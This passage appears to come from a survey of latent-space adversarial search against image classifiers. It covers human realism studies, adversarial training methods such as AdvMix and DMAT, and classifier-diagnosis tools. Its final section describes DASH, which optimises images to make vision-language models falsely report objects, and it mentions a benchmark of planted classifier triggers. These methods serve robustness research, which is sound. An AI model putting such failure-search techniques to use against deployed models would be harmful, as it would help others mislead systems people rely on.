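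The SVHN figures may be unreliable. DLFuzz adds only slight noise, yet only 50% of its valid SVHN images kept their class. Some of the original house numbers may have been hard to read, and the study had no unaltered images for comparison. The ImageNet results come from very few images. The two judges agreed on only ten of Sinvad's 20 images, and found six of those ten valid.

Limiting activations seems to have helped Feature Perturbations on ImageNet, and to have helped its images of house numbers keep their class. It did not help images keep their class on MNIST, where Sinvad did slightly better without it. The two programs also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the limit. It is more reliable to ask people what each image shows, without telling them the intended class, and to count as mistakes only the images where the classifier disagrees with them.

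### Automatic checks and t-SNE plots

Human judgments cost money, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. Riccio and Tonella tested two checks that train a variational autoencoder on real images and reject any image it reconstructs poorly. These checks agreed with people 78% of the time on average. But on ImageNet they accepted every image, including ones that people said showed no real object. The autoencoder had learned so many small features that it could reconstruct almost anything, even a meaningless arrangement of familiar textures. Such checks also can't detect when a 5 has become a 1, because both are ordinary digits.

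Poursaeed and colleagues offer a plot as evidence that their images stay on the manifold. They used a pretrained VGG network to compute features for real celebrity faces, their own adversarial faces and those of Song and colleagues, then used t-SNE to plot the images in two dimensions. Their faces mixed with the real ones, while those of Song and colleagues lay further from the real ones.

t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together. It turns the distances between features into probabilities $p_{ij}$, which are high for images $i$ and $j$ that are close neighbours, and defines similar probabilities $q_{ij}$ for the points in the plot. It then moves the points to minimise

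$$\sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

The penalty is larger for separating true neighbours than for placing unrelated images side by side. A pair with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.0001$ adds 0.046 to the sum, while a pair with the values reversed contributes −0.0005. Placing two unrelated images together raises the sum only indirectly, because the $q_{ij}$ must add up to 1 and other pairs then get less. A plot in which two groups mix is therefore weak evidence that they are alike.

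Separate groups in the plot are better evidence of a difference, but that difference may not be in realism. Song and colleagues used the older CelebA pictures, while the real faces in the plot came from the high-resolution version, so sharpness or cropping might explain the separation. The plot also lacks unaltered StyleGAN faces, which would show what the attack changed. It can't reveal a change of class either, because a man who has lost his beard still belongs among the real faces even if he no longer looks like a man.

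### Human ratings of altered photographs

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran a larger independent study of whether people notice unrestricted attacks. They tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, all against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. One of the diffusion attacks was ACA, which searches the latent space of Stable Diffusion.

The 346 participants first had to pass tests for colour vision and for understanding the task, and the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks. Each participant rated 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 50 images from one attack, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers counted an attack as imperceptible only if they could show statistically that the average ratings of altered and unaltered images differed by less than 0.2. This is stricter than finding no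 significant difference, which could happen simply because a study had too little data.

| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Rating, altered images | Rating, photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
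| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed by a wide margin. AdvPP came closest, but its gap was more than five times the limit, and it rarely fooled the classifier. ACA uses a diffusion model, but its images were not convincing. It tended to replace the photograph with a new image that only vaguely resembled it, with a rather abstract main object and a less detailed background.

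The study sets a demanding standard because its participants were looking for alterations and compared the attacks with real photographs. Poursaeed and colleagues instead report a small drop in realism relative to ordinary StyleGAN images. Attacks may also need larger changes to fool a classifier with adversarial training. Fazlija and colleagues did not include photographs that a diffusion model had reconstructed without an attack, so part of ACA's gap may come from reconstruction. They also left out images generated from scratch, tested no StyleGAN attack and did not ask participants to name the class, which can remain clear even when an image looks altered.

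The study also casts doubt on the automatic scores that many papers report instead of human ratings. Natural Color Fool had the best Fréchet distance of the six, at 147, and AdvPP had the worst, at 1,865, even though people noticed Natural Color Fool's changes most easily and AdvPP's least easily. TOPIQ, which scores each image separately, matched human ratings better than the other measures did, but its correlation with them rarely exceeded 0.3.

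## Training classifiers on the images found

Adversarial training adds to a classifier's training data images that fool it, along with their correct labels. When the images come from PGD, the classifier usually becomes less accurate on ordinary photographs. Images from a latent search should not reduce accuracy in this way if they are realistic and still show their original class, because they are then difficult examples of the same task. Several groups report that accuracy on ordinary photographs rises. This is indirect evidence that the search stays close to real images, but only if adding generated images without any search would not have had the same effect.

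### Semantic adversarial risk

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the expected loss $\mathbb{E}[L(f_\theta(x), y)]$ small. Gowal and colleagues instead minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} L(f_\theta(t(x)), y)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of changes that keep the true class. This is the semantic adversarial risk, the expected loss when each image is changed in the worst way that keeps its true class.

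Nobody can list all such changes, so Gowal and colleagues define them through a generator $g$. They split the latent code into two parts, $w = (w_\parallel, w_\perp)$, and assume that

$$P(y \mid w_\parallel, w_\perp) = P(y \mid w_\parallel).$$

For handwritten digits, $w_\parallel$ might control the shape and $w_\perp$ the colour. The assumption allows colour and digit to be correlated in the training data. It requires only that colour adds no information about the digit once the shape is known. $\mathcal{T}$ then consists of every change from $g(w_\parallel, w_\perp)$ to $g(w_\parallel, w'_\perp)$, and the training problem becomes

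$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{w'_\perp} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_\parallel, w'_\perp)), y\big)\Big].$$

The original $w_\perp$ has dropped out, so the photograph only has to supply $w_\parallel$ and the label.

Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.1 on red digits and 3 on green ones, and 99.9% of the digits are red. The ordinary expected loss is 0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 3 ≈ 0.103, so reducing the loss on green digits would barely lower it during training. The semantic adversarial risk is 3, because every digit could have been green.

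The method assumes that $w_\perp$ does not affect the true class. If it does, the worst choice of $w_\perp$ may turn the image into another class, and training then teaches the classifier the wrong label.

### The AdvMix algorithm

Gowal and colleagues call their method AdvMix, short for adversarial mixing with disentangled representations. They use StyleGAN's coarse vectors as $w_\parallel$ and its fine vectors as $w_\perp$. For a photograph $x$ with label $y$, the published code works as follows:

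1. Find a code for $x$ with their encoder and keep its coarse vectors, $w_\parallel$. This happens once per photograph, before training.
2. Draw a random $z$, pass it through the mapping network and take the fine vectors of the result as the starting point $w_\perp^0$.
3. Generate $g(w_\parallel, w_\perp^k)$, compute the classifier's loss and take the step
$$w_\perp^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(w_\perp^k + 0.005\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{w_\perp} L(f_\theta(g(w_\parallel, w_\perp^k)), y)\big)\Big),$$
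where the projection $\Pi$ keeps every number within 0.03 of its value in $w_\perp^0$.
4. Take seven such steps, then return to step 2 with a new $z$. After five starting points, keep the image with the highest loss.
5. Train the classifier on that image with the label $y$.

Gowal and colleagues draw codes at random, which are nearly always typical, and keep the search close to them. In theory, the search could use any $z$ in the shell of typical codes, but computing gradients through the mapping network is inefficient. Each image combines two codes, as mixing regularisation did when StyleGAN was trained, so its layer styles should be less unusual than those from a search that changes every layer freely. Each training image requires 35 gradient computations through the generator.

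The control, RandMix, stops after step 2. It combines the photograph's coarse vectors with random fine ones and trains on the result. Both methods use the same generator and the same encoded photographs, so any difference between them comes from how they choose the fine styles.

### Coloured digits

Gowal and colleagues first tested the two methods on MNIST digits they had coloured. Each digit had its own typical colour in the training set, so a classifier could learn the colour instead of the shape, but the colours were random in the test set. Both methods beat ordinary training, PGD training and mixup (which averages pairs of images and their labels) at every strength of the correlation between digit and colour.

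They then trained StyleGAN on data in which some colours were rare. In one experiment, the classifier was a convolutional network and zeros, or zeros and ones, dominated the generator's training data, which made their colours dominate too. In the other, the digits were only red, green or blue and the classifier was linear. The table gives accuracy on the test digits:

| Classifier | Generator's training data | RandMix | AdvMix |
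|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Unbiased | 99.11% | 99.19% |
| Convolutional | Mostly zeros and ones | 98.87% | 99.07% |
| Convolutional | Mostly zeros | 97.63% | 98.79% |
| Linear | Unbiased | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| Linear | 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| Linear | 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

When nearly all digits are red, RandMix rarely produces a green or blue one, and the classifier never learns to recognise them. AdvMix searches for colours the classifier gets wrong, so its accuracy hardly depends on how common each colour is. With an unbiased generator, random sampling covers every colour, and RandMix is 3.5 percentage points more accurate. Gowal and colleagues suggest this may be because adversarial training is less stable. The gap is small in the convolutional experiment, probably because every colour there mixes red, green and blue, so training on a few colours also teaches the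 network something about the others.

The gradient steps may not be the main reason for AdvMix's lead. If the generator reproduces the proportions of its training data, 0.1% of the digits RandMix generates are green or blue in the most biased case. AdvMix draws five starting styles for each image, so at least one is green or blue for $1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$ of images. RandMix reached 83.18% when 1% of the digits were not red, so choosing the worst of five random draws might achieve much of the gain without gradient steps. Gowal and colleagues did not test that variant.

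### Smiles and other attributes

The second test used the celebrity faces of CelebA and an existing StyleGAN. Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers for four attributes and measured their accuracy on unaltered test photographs:

| Attribute | Ordinary training | PGD training, $\epsilon = 4/255$ | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.49% | 95.34% | 96.70% | 97.56% |
| 2 (smiling) | 90.22% | 91.11% | 90.36% | 92.29% |
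| 3 | 83.52% | 81.43% | 84.49% | 85.65% |
| 4 | 78.05% | 76.61% | 76.41% | 79.47% |

For smiles, AdvMix lowers the error rate from 9.78% to 7.71%, a relative reduction of 21%. Across the four attributes, it beats ordinary training by an average of 1.7 percentage points, while RandMix makes almost no difference (−0.1), so adding generated images with random fine styles can't explain the gain. This is the best evidence in the literature on StyleGAN that choosing styles adversarially itself helps on real photographs.

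The competing methods do better than the paper's summary suggests. PGD training with $\epsilon = 4/255$ improved smile detection and beat RandMix, although Gowal and colleagues write that PGD training consistently lowers accuracy on clean images. CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another and needs no generator, matched AdvMix on attribute 3 with 85.67%.

They also ran the AdvMix search on the test photographs, with ten starting points each, and counted a photograph as misclassified if any variant fooled the classifier. Accuracy on smiles was 18.60% after ordinary training, 23.51% after RandMix, 60.93% after PGD training and 74.55% after AdvMix, so RandMix gave little protection against the worst case. For attribute 4, accuracy after ordinary training was 0.23%, which means new fine styles could fool the classifier on nearly every face.

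That could mean the classifier relies far too much on colour, or that colour really matters for attribute 4. Gowal and colleagues withheld the names of all attributes except smiling because they considered them sensitive, so readers can't judge whether the fine styles are irrelevant to those attributes. The fine styles do seem irrelevant to smiling. Gowal and colleagues also reduced all the images to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes most fine texture and leaves mainly changes of colour and tone.

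### Retraining on altered scenes and faces

Poursaeed and colleagues avoid encoding photographs. They draw random codes, search StyleGAN's styles and noise for images that fool the classifier, and add these to the training data. They keep only images that fool the classifier within ten steps. In the 2021 version of the work, Poursaeed and colleagues explain that half of the training images are adversarial and that the search changes a pair of neighbouring layers at a time, such as layers 1 and 2 or 3 and 4, to make the images more varied. They also add results for CIFAR-10 and object detection:

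| Task | Clean images, before | Clean images, after | Attacked images, before | Attacked images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes | 88.9% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| CelebA-HQ, gender | 95.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 76.4% |
| Segmentation | 67.9% | 69.3% | 2.7% | 60.2% |
| Object detection (average precision) | 39.0 | 40.2 | 2.0 | 33.7 |

Accuracy on clean images rises in every row, which makes a chance result less likely, but the gains are small. On LSUN, the retrained network classifies six more images per thousand correctly, and Poursaeed and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Some figures are inconsistent. The text of the 2019 paper gives the original LSUN accuracy as 87.7%, but its table gives 88.9%, and the 2021 version lowers the retrained segmentation accuracy from 69.3% to 69.1%.

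Retraining on images made with Song and colleagues' method instead lowered accuracy on clean images, from 99.5% to 98.2% on MNIST, from 97.8% to 96.4% on SVHN's house numbers, and from 98.0% to 96.9% on CelebA. Poursaeed and colleagues conclude that their images are closer to real ones. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since people saw the intended class in fewer than nine in ten of the digits that Song and colleagues generated to attack certified defences. But the two retraining experiments used different generators, datasets and classifiers, so they don't show which difference explains the opposite results.

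### Could more generated images explain the gain?

Retraining in this way shows the network many new images of bedrooms, kitchens and faces, which could affect its performance even without a search for difficult ones. To isolate the effect of the search, Poursaeed and colleagues would have needed to train two more networks, one on the same number of unaltered StyleGAN images and one on images with random style changes of the same size. Neither version of their work reports such a comparison.

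The paper's one related control trainedl on images from a weak pixel attack with a limited number of steps. This lowered accuracy on clean images, so mild adversarial training doesn't automatically help. But a pixel attack only adds noise to existing photographs and supplies no new scenes, so the control doesn't test the effect of extra data.

It is unclear from other groups' results whether the gains come from the adversarial search or just from additional data. Chai and colleagues trained a cat classifier on generated variations, without any adversarial search, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs rose by 0.9 percentage points, more than Poursaeed and colleagues gained on LSUN. On CelebA, however, AdvMix improved accuracy on average and RandMix did not. The improvements on LSUN, CIFAR-10 and the other tasks could therefore come entirely from additional data, but the higher accuracy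 on attacked images probably requires the search, because RandMix helped little there.

### Attacks that the classifier has not seen

The main addition in the 2021 version is a test against attacks that played no part in training. Poursaeed and colleagues compared their LSUN network with networks trained on PGD images, on PGD images with AdvProp, and on images from a perceptual attack. AdvProp normalises clean and adversarial images separately inside the network, and the perceptual attack limits a change by how visible it should be. The table gives accuracy in percent, with an asterisk where the network was trained on that kind of attack:

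| Training | Clean | PGD | Spatial distortion | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN search | 89.5 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 52.3 | 28.9 |
| PGD | 81.2 | 56.7* | 5.1 | 37.9 | 2.8 |
| PGD with AdvProp | 89.4 | 57.6* | 6.0 | 38.5 | 3.5 |
| Perceptual attack | 72.4 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 30.1* |

Training on StyleGAN images gives useful protection against all four attacks without lowering clean accuracy. This supports the idea that training on varied changes, from pose to colour, prepares a network for more kinds of attack than training on pixel noise does. Perceptual training protects almost as well but results in much lower clean accuracy.

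The paper's averages exaggerate the lead of StyleGAN training over perceptual training. On unseen attacks, they are 42.1% for StyleGAN training and 36.5% for perceptual training, but only the second average includes the StyleGAN attack. On the three attacks that neither network was trained on, the averages are 46.5% and 43.0%. AdvProp's average of 22.7% includes PGD, which it was trained on, and drops to 14.0% without it.

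In a further test, which used new data instead of new attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues trained a network to distinguish cars from cats in LSUN and then tested it on ImageNet photographs of both. Retraining raised its accuracy from 94.2% to 94.7% on LSUN and from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet. The gain carries over to ImageNet, but this test also lacks a control with unaltered generated images.

Gowal and colleagues restrict AdvMix to fine styles. Poursaeed and colleagues object to this restriction, arguing that coarse changes don't alter labels such as gender. That is doubtful, since their own search removed beards. Coarse changes are probably safe for bedrooms, but the restriction seems justified for faces.

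### Errors on the manifold as ordinary errors

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, offer an explanation of why images from a latent search should help accuracy when pixel attacks hurt it. Take a path $x(s)$ along the manifold of real images that starts at a photograph $x(0)$. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero everywhere on this path, so the loss doesn't change along it:

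$$0 = \frac{d}{ds} L(x(s), y)\Big|_{s=0} = \nabla_x L^\top x'(0).$$

If a classifier has the same loss on a photograph and all nearby real images, the gradient of the loss at the photograph is perpendicular to the manifold of real images. An attack that follows the gradient in pixel space therefore leaves the manifold almost directly. This argument is approximate, because no trained classifier has exactly the same loss on all nearby real images.

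Stutz and colleagues built a dataset with a known manifold. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. When they attacked a letter with PGD and looked for the closest image on the manifold, they nearly always got the original letter back. A network trained on PGD images therefore has to learn noise patterns as well as letters. It needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much training data to match the accuracy of a normally trained network.

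The images found by a latent search lie on the manifold and could occur in real data, so Stutz and colleagues regard misclassifying them as ordinary generalisation error. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more data, test error fell and the latent search succeeded less often, but PGD, which produces images off the manifold, succeeded about as often as before.

The researchers then trained networks on the images the search had found. For datasets without a known manifold, they trained a separate generator for each class, which makes it harder for the search to turn one class into another. Each generator had only ten latent coordinates. Training on the search results clearly improved accuracy on the letters, especially when there were few training images, and also helped on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters. The benefit was smaller on Fashion-MNIST and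 CelebA, where the generated images resembled the data less closely.

A second experiment replaced the generator with shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. Choosing these transformations adversarially improved accuracy on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST more than choosing them at random. Like AdvMix's lead over RandMix, this result suggests that training on difficult examples helps more than training on random ones. It also suggests that the poor generator limited the benefit on Fashion-MNIST, since the advantage of adversarial selection returned once the changes were realistic by design.

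Fixing errors on the manifold may not raise test accuracy much. Errors can lie close to most images and still be extremely rare, as in the spheres experiment by Gilmer and colleagues. This may be why retraining on LSUN raised accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 78.4% but raised accuracy on clean images by only 0.6 points.

### Latent and pixel attacks together

Latent training and pixel training protect against different errors, so Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, combined them. They selected 76,680 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, trained StyleGAN on most of them and replaced every photograph $x_i$ with its reconstruction $g(w_i)$. All the images in the resulting dataset lie exactly in the generator's range. Their method, dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT), minimises

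$$\sum_i \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon} L(f_\theta(g(w_i) + \delta), y_i) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty < \eta} L(f_\theta(g(w_i + \lambda)), y_i)\Big],$$

with $\epsilon = 4/255$ for pixels and $\eta = 0.02$ for the latent code. The first term on its own is ordinary PGD training, and the second is latent training. The attacks in the table take 50 steps, and "fog" is an attack that none of the networks saw in training. The last column gives accuracy on the original photographs:

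| Training | Clean reconstructions | Pixel attack | Latent attack | Fog | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0.03% | 67.21% |
| Pixel, 5 steps | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% | 19.76% | 71.08% |
| Latent, 1 step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% | 11.12% | 79.15% |
| Latent, 5 steps | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% | 22.39% | 73.88% |
| DMAT | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% | 31.78% | 74.72% |

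Latent training raised clean accuracy but gave the networks almost no protection against pixel attacks, as the perpendicular gradient would suggest. DMAT kept nearly all of the protection of pixel training and was 4.7 points more accurate on clean images. It also outperformed pixel training by 1 to 12 points on all seven unseen attacks that Lin and colleagues tried on the reconstructions.

Training with one step of latent search gave higher clean accuracy than training with five. Perhaps the five-step search more often produced images that no longer showed the labelled class, which could happen because a single generator covered all ten classes. Lin and colleagues report no human check of the labels. They also report no network trained on random latent changes, so their results don't separate the effect of the search from the effect of more varied data.

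On the original photographs, a network given one-step latent training scored 12 points higher than the ordinary network. But the ordinary network had been trained on reconstructions and lost 7.5 points when tested on photographs. Latent training therefore clearly helps a network cope with the difference between reconstructions and photographs. Lin and colleagues don't report results for a network trained directly on the photographs, which would be the fair comparison, so we don't know whether latent training beats ordinary training on real images.

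Under PGD attack, Lin and colleagues' latent-only networks classified at most 0.25% of images correctly, while Poursaeed and colleagues' StyleGAN-trained LSUN network classified 39.4% correctly. Part of the difference probably arises because Poursaeed and colleagues also search StyleGAN's noise inputs, so some of their training images resemble the results of a pixel attack. The PGD attacks in the two tests may also have differed in strength.

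### Training with diffusion models in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion models now play a large part in adversarial training, but mostly as a source of ordinary images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes pixel-based adversarial training on large amounts of diffusion-generated data as arguably the most effective recipe so far. The diffusion model only supplies more starting images, and the search for adversarial examples takes place in pixel space. Because the extra generated data helps so much here, it is more important to control for it in latent training, although these results concern robustness to pixel attacks rather than accuracy on clean photographs.

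The same paper also proposes training the classifier's features to resemble the diffusion model's internal features. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, 2025) goes further and trains only a small classifier on top of frozen diffusion features. This gives some robustness with little compute, but the classifier performs worse than the best adversarially trained networks on both clean and attacked images. Neither approach trains on images found by a latent search.

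*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) uses images found by latent search to train a detector that distinguishes AI-generated images from photographs. The search produced images that a simple detector mistook for real ones, and training a second detector on them raised its average score in tests of generalisation from 79.19 to 94.63. Training on images from three pixel-space attacks also helped, but much less.

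This gain is far larger than any on LSUN or CelebA. The task avoids the main weakness of latent training because every image the search finds is generated, so the label "generated" stays correct however far the search moves and whether or not the image looks realistic. The gain is therefore little evidence about whether latent searches stay on the natural-image manifold. The comparison with pixel attacks also can't separate the effect of the search from the effect of new generated images, because pixel attacks only add noise to existing ones.

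## Using latent search to diagnose a classifier

Diagnosing a classifier's failure means identifying the attribute responsible, such as the glasses on a young face that an age classifier calls old. Retraining on images that fool the classifier can fix the failure without revealing its cause. Latent search can reveal the cause if it changes one attribute at a time and records how the classifier's output changes. Someone still has to judge whether the attribute should matter, because a changed output isn't always a mistake. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that an output that changes with a non-causal feature may mean the classifier learned a shortcut from its training data.

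### StylEx

A generator trained only to imitate photographs may leave out the details that a classifier depends on. Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, therefore build the classifier $f$ into the training of a StyleGAN2. In their system, StylEx, an encoder $e$ turns a photograph $x$ into a code, and the generator receives that code along with the classifier's output, so the reconstruction is $x' = g(e(x), f(x))$. To StyleGAN2's usual losses they add

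$$\|x' - x\|_1 + d(x', x) + \|e(x') - e(x)\|_1 + D_{KL}(f(x') \,\|\, f(x)),$$

where $d$ is the perceptual distance LPIPS. The first three terms make the reconstruction resemble the photograph. The last is small when the classifier gives the same answer for both, so the generator can't drop a detail that the classifier uses.

After training, a search called AttFind looks for single style values that push images towards a class $y$:

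1. Take a set of images that the classifier does not assign to $y$. For each image, move every style value up and down in turn, and record the change in the classifier's raw score for $y$.
2. Average the changes over the images. Discard any style value that raises the score in both directions.
3. Select the style value and direction with the largest average effect.
4. Remove the images on which that change had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

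Because of step 4, later rounds look for attributes that matter on the images the earlier ones left unexplained.

Lang and colleagues tested whether people can recognise the attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute changing, then had to say which of two further animations showed the same attribute. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison method was that of Wu and colleagues, which selects style values in an ordinary StyleGAN2 by how much they differ between the classes. A second test counted how many of 1,000 images changed class when the program altered up to ten of the selected style values:

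| Classifier | Recognised, Wu and colleagues | Recognised, StylEx | Class changed, Wu and colleagues | Class changed, AttFind on ordinary StyleGAN2 | Class changed, StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78.3% | 96.0% | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 85.0% | 98.3% | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 65.0% | 93.3% | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cat species | Not tested | Not tested | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
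| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.0% | 91.6% | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | Not tested | Not tested | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

On faces, AttFind accounts for nearly all the improvement, and training with the classifier adds less than one percentage point. On retinas, training with the classifier is essential because the ordinary generator produced only healthy retinas.

Other participants described each change in one to four words. For the strongest attribute of the age classifier, they all used the word "glasses". Every description shared a word for all but one of the StylEx attributes, but for fewer than half of the attributes from the comparison method. For leaves and retinas, the top attributes matched known signs of disease, whereas glasses are a more suspicious cue for age. Lang and colleagues stress that StylEx explains what the classifier has learned, not what determines the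 true label.

### Zero-shot Model Diagnosis

StylEx needs a new generator for each classifier, and people have to name what it finds. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents ZOOM, a method that uses an existing StyleGAN2 and has the user name the attributes first. ZOOM then measures how strongly each attribute affects the classifier. To turn the names into image edits, it uses CLIP, a network that maps texts and images into the same space. For glasses, ZOOM subtracts CLIP's vector for "a face" from its vector for "a face with eyeglasses". A matrix then converts the difference into a direction $\Delta s_i$ in S, the space of style values. The matrix comes from an earlier method that changes each style value and measures the resulting change in CLIP's vector for the image.

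The edited image is

$$\hat x = g\left(s + \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \frac{\Delta s_i}{\|\Delta s_i\|}\right),$$

and the search adjusts only the strengths $a_1, \dots, a_N$, one for each attribute on the list. It minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The first rewards a change in the classifier's answer. The second keeps the structure of the image close to the original, and the third keeps CLIP's judgment of the true class the same. Without the third, a search against a glasses classifier could simply remove the glasses. Each strength stays within a fixed limit, 30 in the main tests.

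To rank the attributes, ZOOM optimises each strength alone and averages the change in the classifier's probability over many images:

$$h_i = \mathbb{E}_x\, |f(x) - f(\hat x_i)|.$$

A classifier for cats and dogs was most sensitive to green eyes and vertical pupils, which are sensible cues. A glasses classifier was most sensitive to bushy eyebrows. The ranking of attributes depends partly on scale, because steps of equal length in S may not produce equally visible changes.

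Luo and colleagues tested the ranking on classifiers they had deliberately biased. They trained an age classifier on 10,000 photographs of young people with bangs, 10,000 of older people without bangs, and only 100 of each of the other two combinations. ZOOM ranked bangs first, and it also identified the planted attribute in their other biased classifiers. This is good evidence that ZOOM can find a dominant shortcut if it is on the user's list of attributes, but it can't find one that isn't listed.

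Changing more attributes at once fools a classifier more often. The search changed the age classifier's answer on 62.0% of images with five attributes and on 91.0% with eight. But a successful combination doesn't show which attribute caused the change. In a study with 34 participants, people agreed 88% to 94% of the time that the edited image had kept its true class, so a small share of the classifier's apparent mistakes may be correct answers.

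### Misleading associations and pasted objects

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, need neither a list of attributes nor a generator with separate controls. They add a perturbation $\delta$ to the internal activations of BigGAN, an ImageNet generator, so that it draws a small patch. The program pastes the patch into photographs and minimises

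$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau,l}\big[L(f(A(x, \delta, \tau, l)), y_{\text{target}})\big] + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}.$$

Here $A$ pastes the patch into photograph $x$ at position $l$ after a random distortion $\tau$, such as a rotation or blur. $\mathrm{TV}$ penalises fine, noisy patterns. Because one patch has to work on many photographs, it can't depend on the pixels of any single photograph. Casper and colleagues printed the best ten of 100 patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects. The classifier still gave the wrong target class an average probability of 31%.

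A person then looks at the patches and guesses which feature caused the error. Patches that made the classifier label bees as flies showed coloured circles, which suggested traffic lights. The patches can't confirm such a guess, since the classifier might be responding to a pattern that people overlook. Casper and colleagues therefore pasted a photograph of a real traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier's label changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence. In the same way, they found that a blue object could make it label an Indian elephant as an African one.

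For most of these tests, the researchers tried ten natural objects and published the six most affected of 50 photographs. The results show that the associations exist, but not how often they mislead the classifier. Pasting in unrelated objects of the same size would show how much of the effect is specific to traffic lights.

A later benchmark gives broader support. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 bugs in an ImageNet classifier, for example by training it to label images containing a fork as cicadas. Of seven existing methods that generate images to reveal such bugs, the BigGAN patches helped people most, on average, to identify the triggers, such as the fork. Sixteen tools that highlight the parts of an image important to the classifier's decision often did no better than a simple edge detector, even on images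 that contained the trigger. But planted bugs tend to be unusually strong associations, so subtler shortcuts may be harder to find.

### Failure searches with diffusion models

Recent work replaces the GAN with a diffusion model. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) trains a separate small steering network for each test image and reports 20% to 100% more relevant failures than methods that perturb or recombine latent codes. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) searches latent space without the classifier's gradients and measures how far each failing image drifts in meaning from its starting point.

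Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, go further and use the generated images only to find real ones. They study vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The failure they look for is a "yes" to "Can you see a leopard in this image?" when there is no leopard. Their method works in stages:

1. A language model writes 50 prompts for scenes that might suggest the object without containing it.
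2. A one-step diffusion model turns each prompt into an image. The program then optimises the embedding $c$ of the prompt to minimise
$$-\log p_{\text{VLM}}(\text{yes} \mid g(c)) - \log\big(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{object} \mid g(c))\big).$$
The first term rewards a "yes" from the model under test. The second penalises images in which a separate object detector finds the object, so the search can't succeed by drawing a leopard.
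3. For each optimised image, the program retrieves the 20 most similar pictures from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. It keeps those for which the model answers "yes" and the detector finds no object.
4. It retrieves 50 neighbours of each remaining picture, applies the same test and groups the failures into clusters. A large cluster indicates a systematic error.

Augustin and colleagues ran this for 380 objects and compared it with a version that skips step 2 and retrieves pictures from the text prompts directly:

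| Model tested | Images, text prompts | Images, optimised | Clusters, text prompts | Clusters, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 221,700 | 1,892 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 162,400 | 252,000 | 3,632 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 78,500 | 133,800 | 2,001 | 3,229 |

The optimised images led to more failures for every model, although part of the gain may come from retrieving with images instead of text. The failures were also less predictable. For "dam", the text prompts retrieved waterfalls and other water, while the optimised images also retrieved cartoon frogs and orange leaves.

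People checked ten random pictures for each object from the optimised search on PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and 7.8% were ambiguous, so most of the errors were real. Some errors depended on the wording of the question. When it was close to one used in PaliGemma's training, the model's answer was "yes" for only 31% of the pictures. The failures were also partly specific to each model. On average, pictures found with other models caused errors in Qwen2-VL-72B 18% of the time and in Llama 3.2-VL 11% of the time. Fine-tuning PaliGemma on the failures raised its accuracy on a separate set of difficult pictures from 56.4% to 68.0%.

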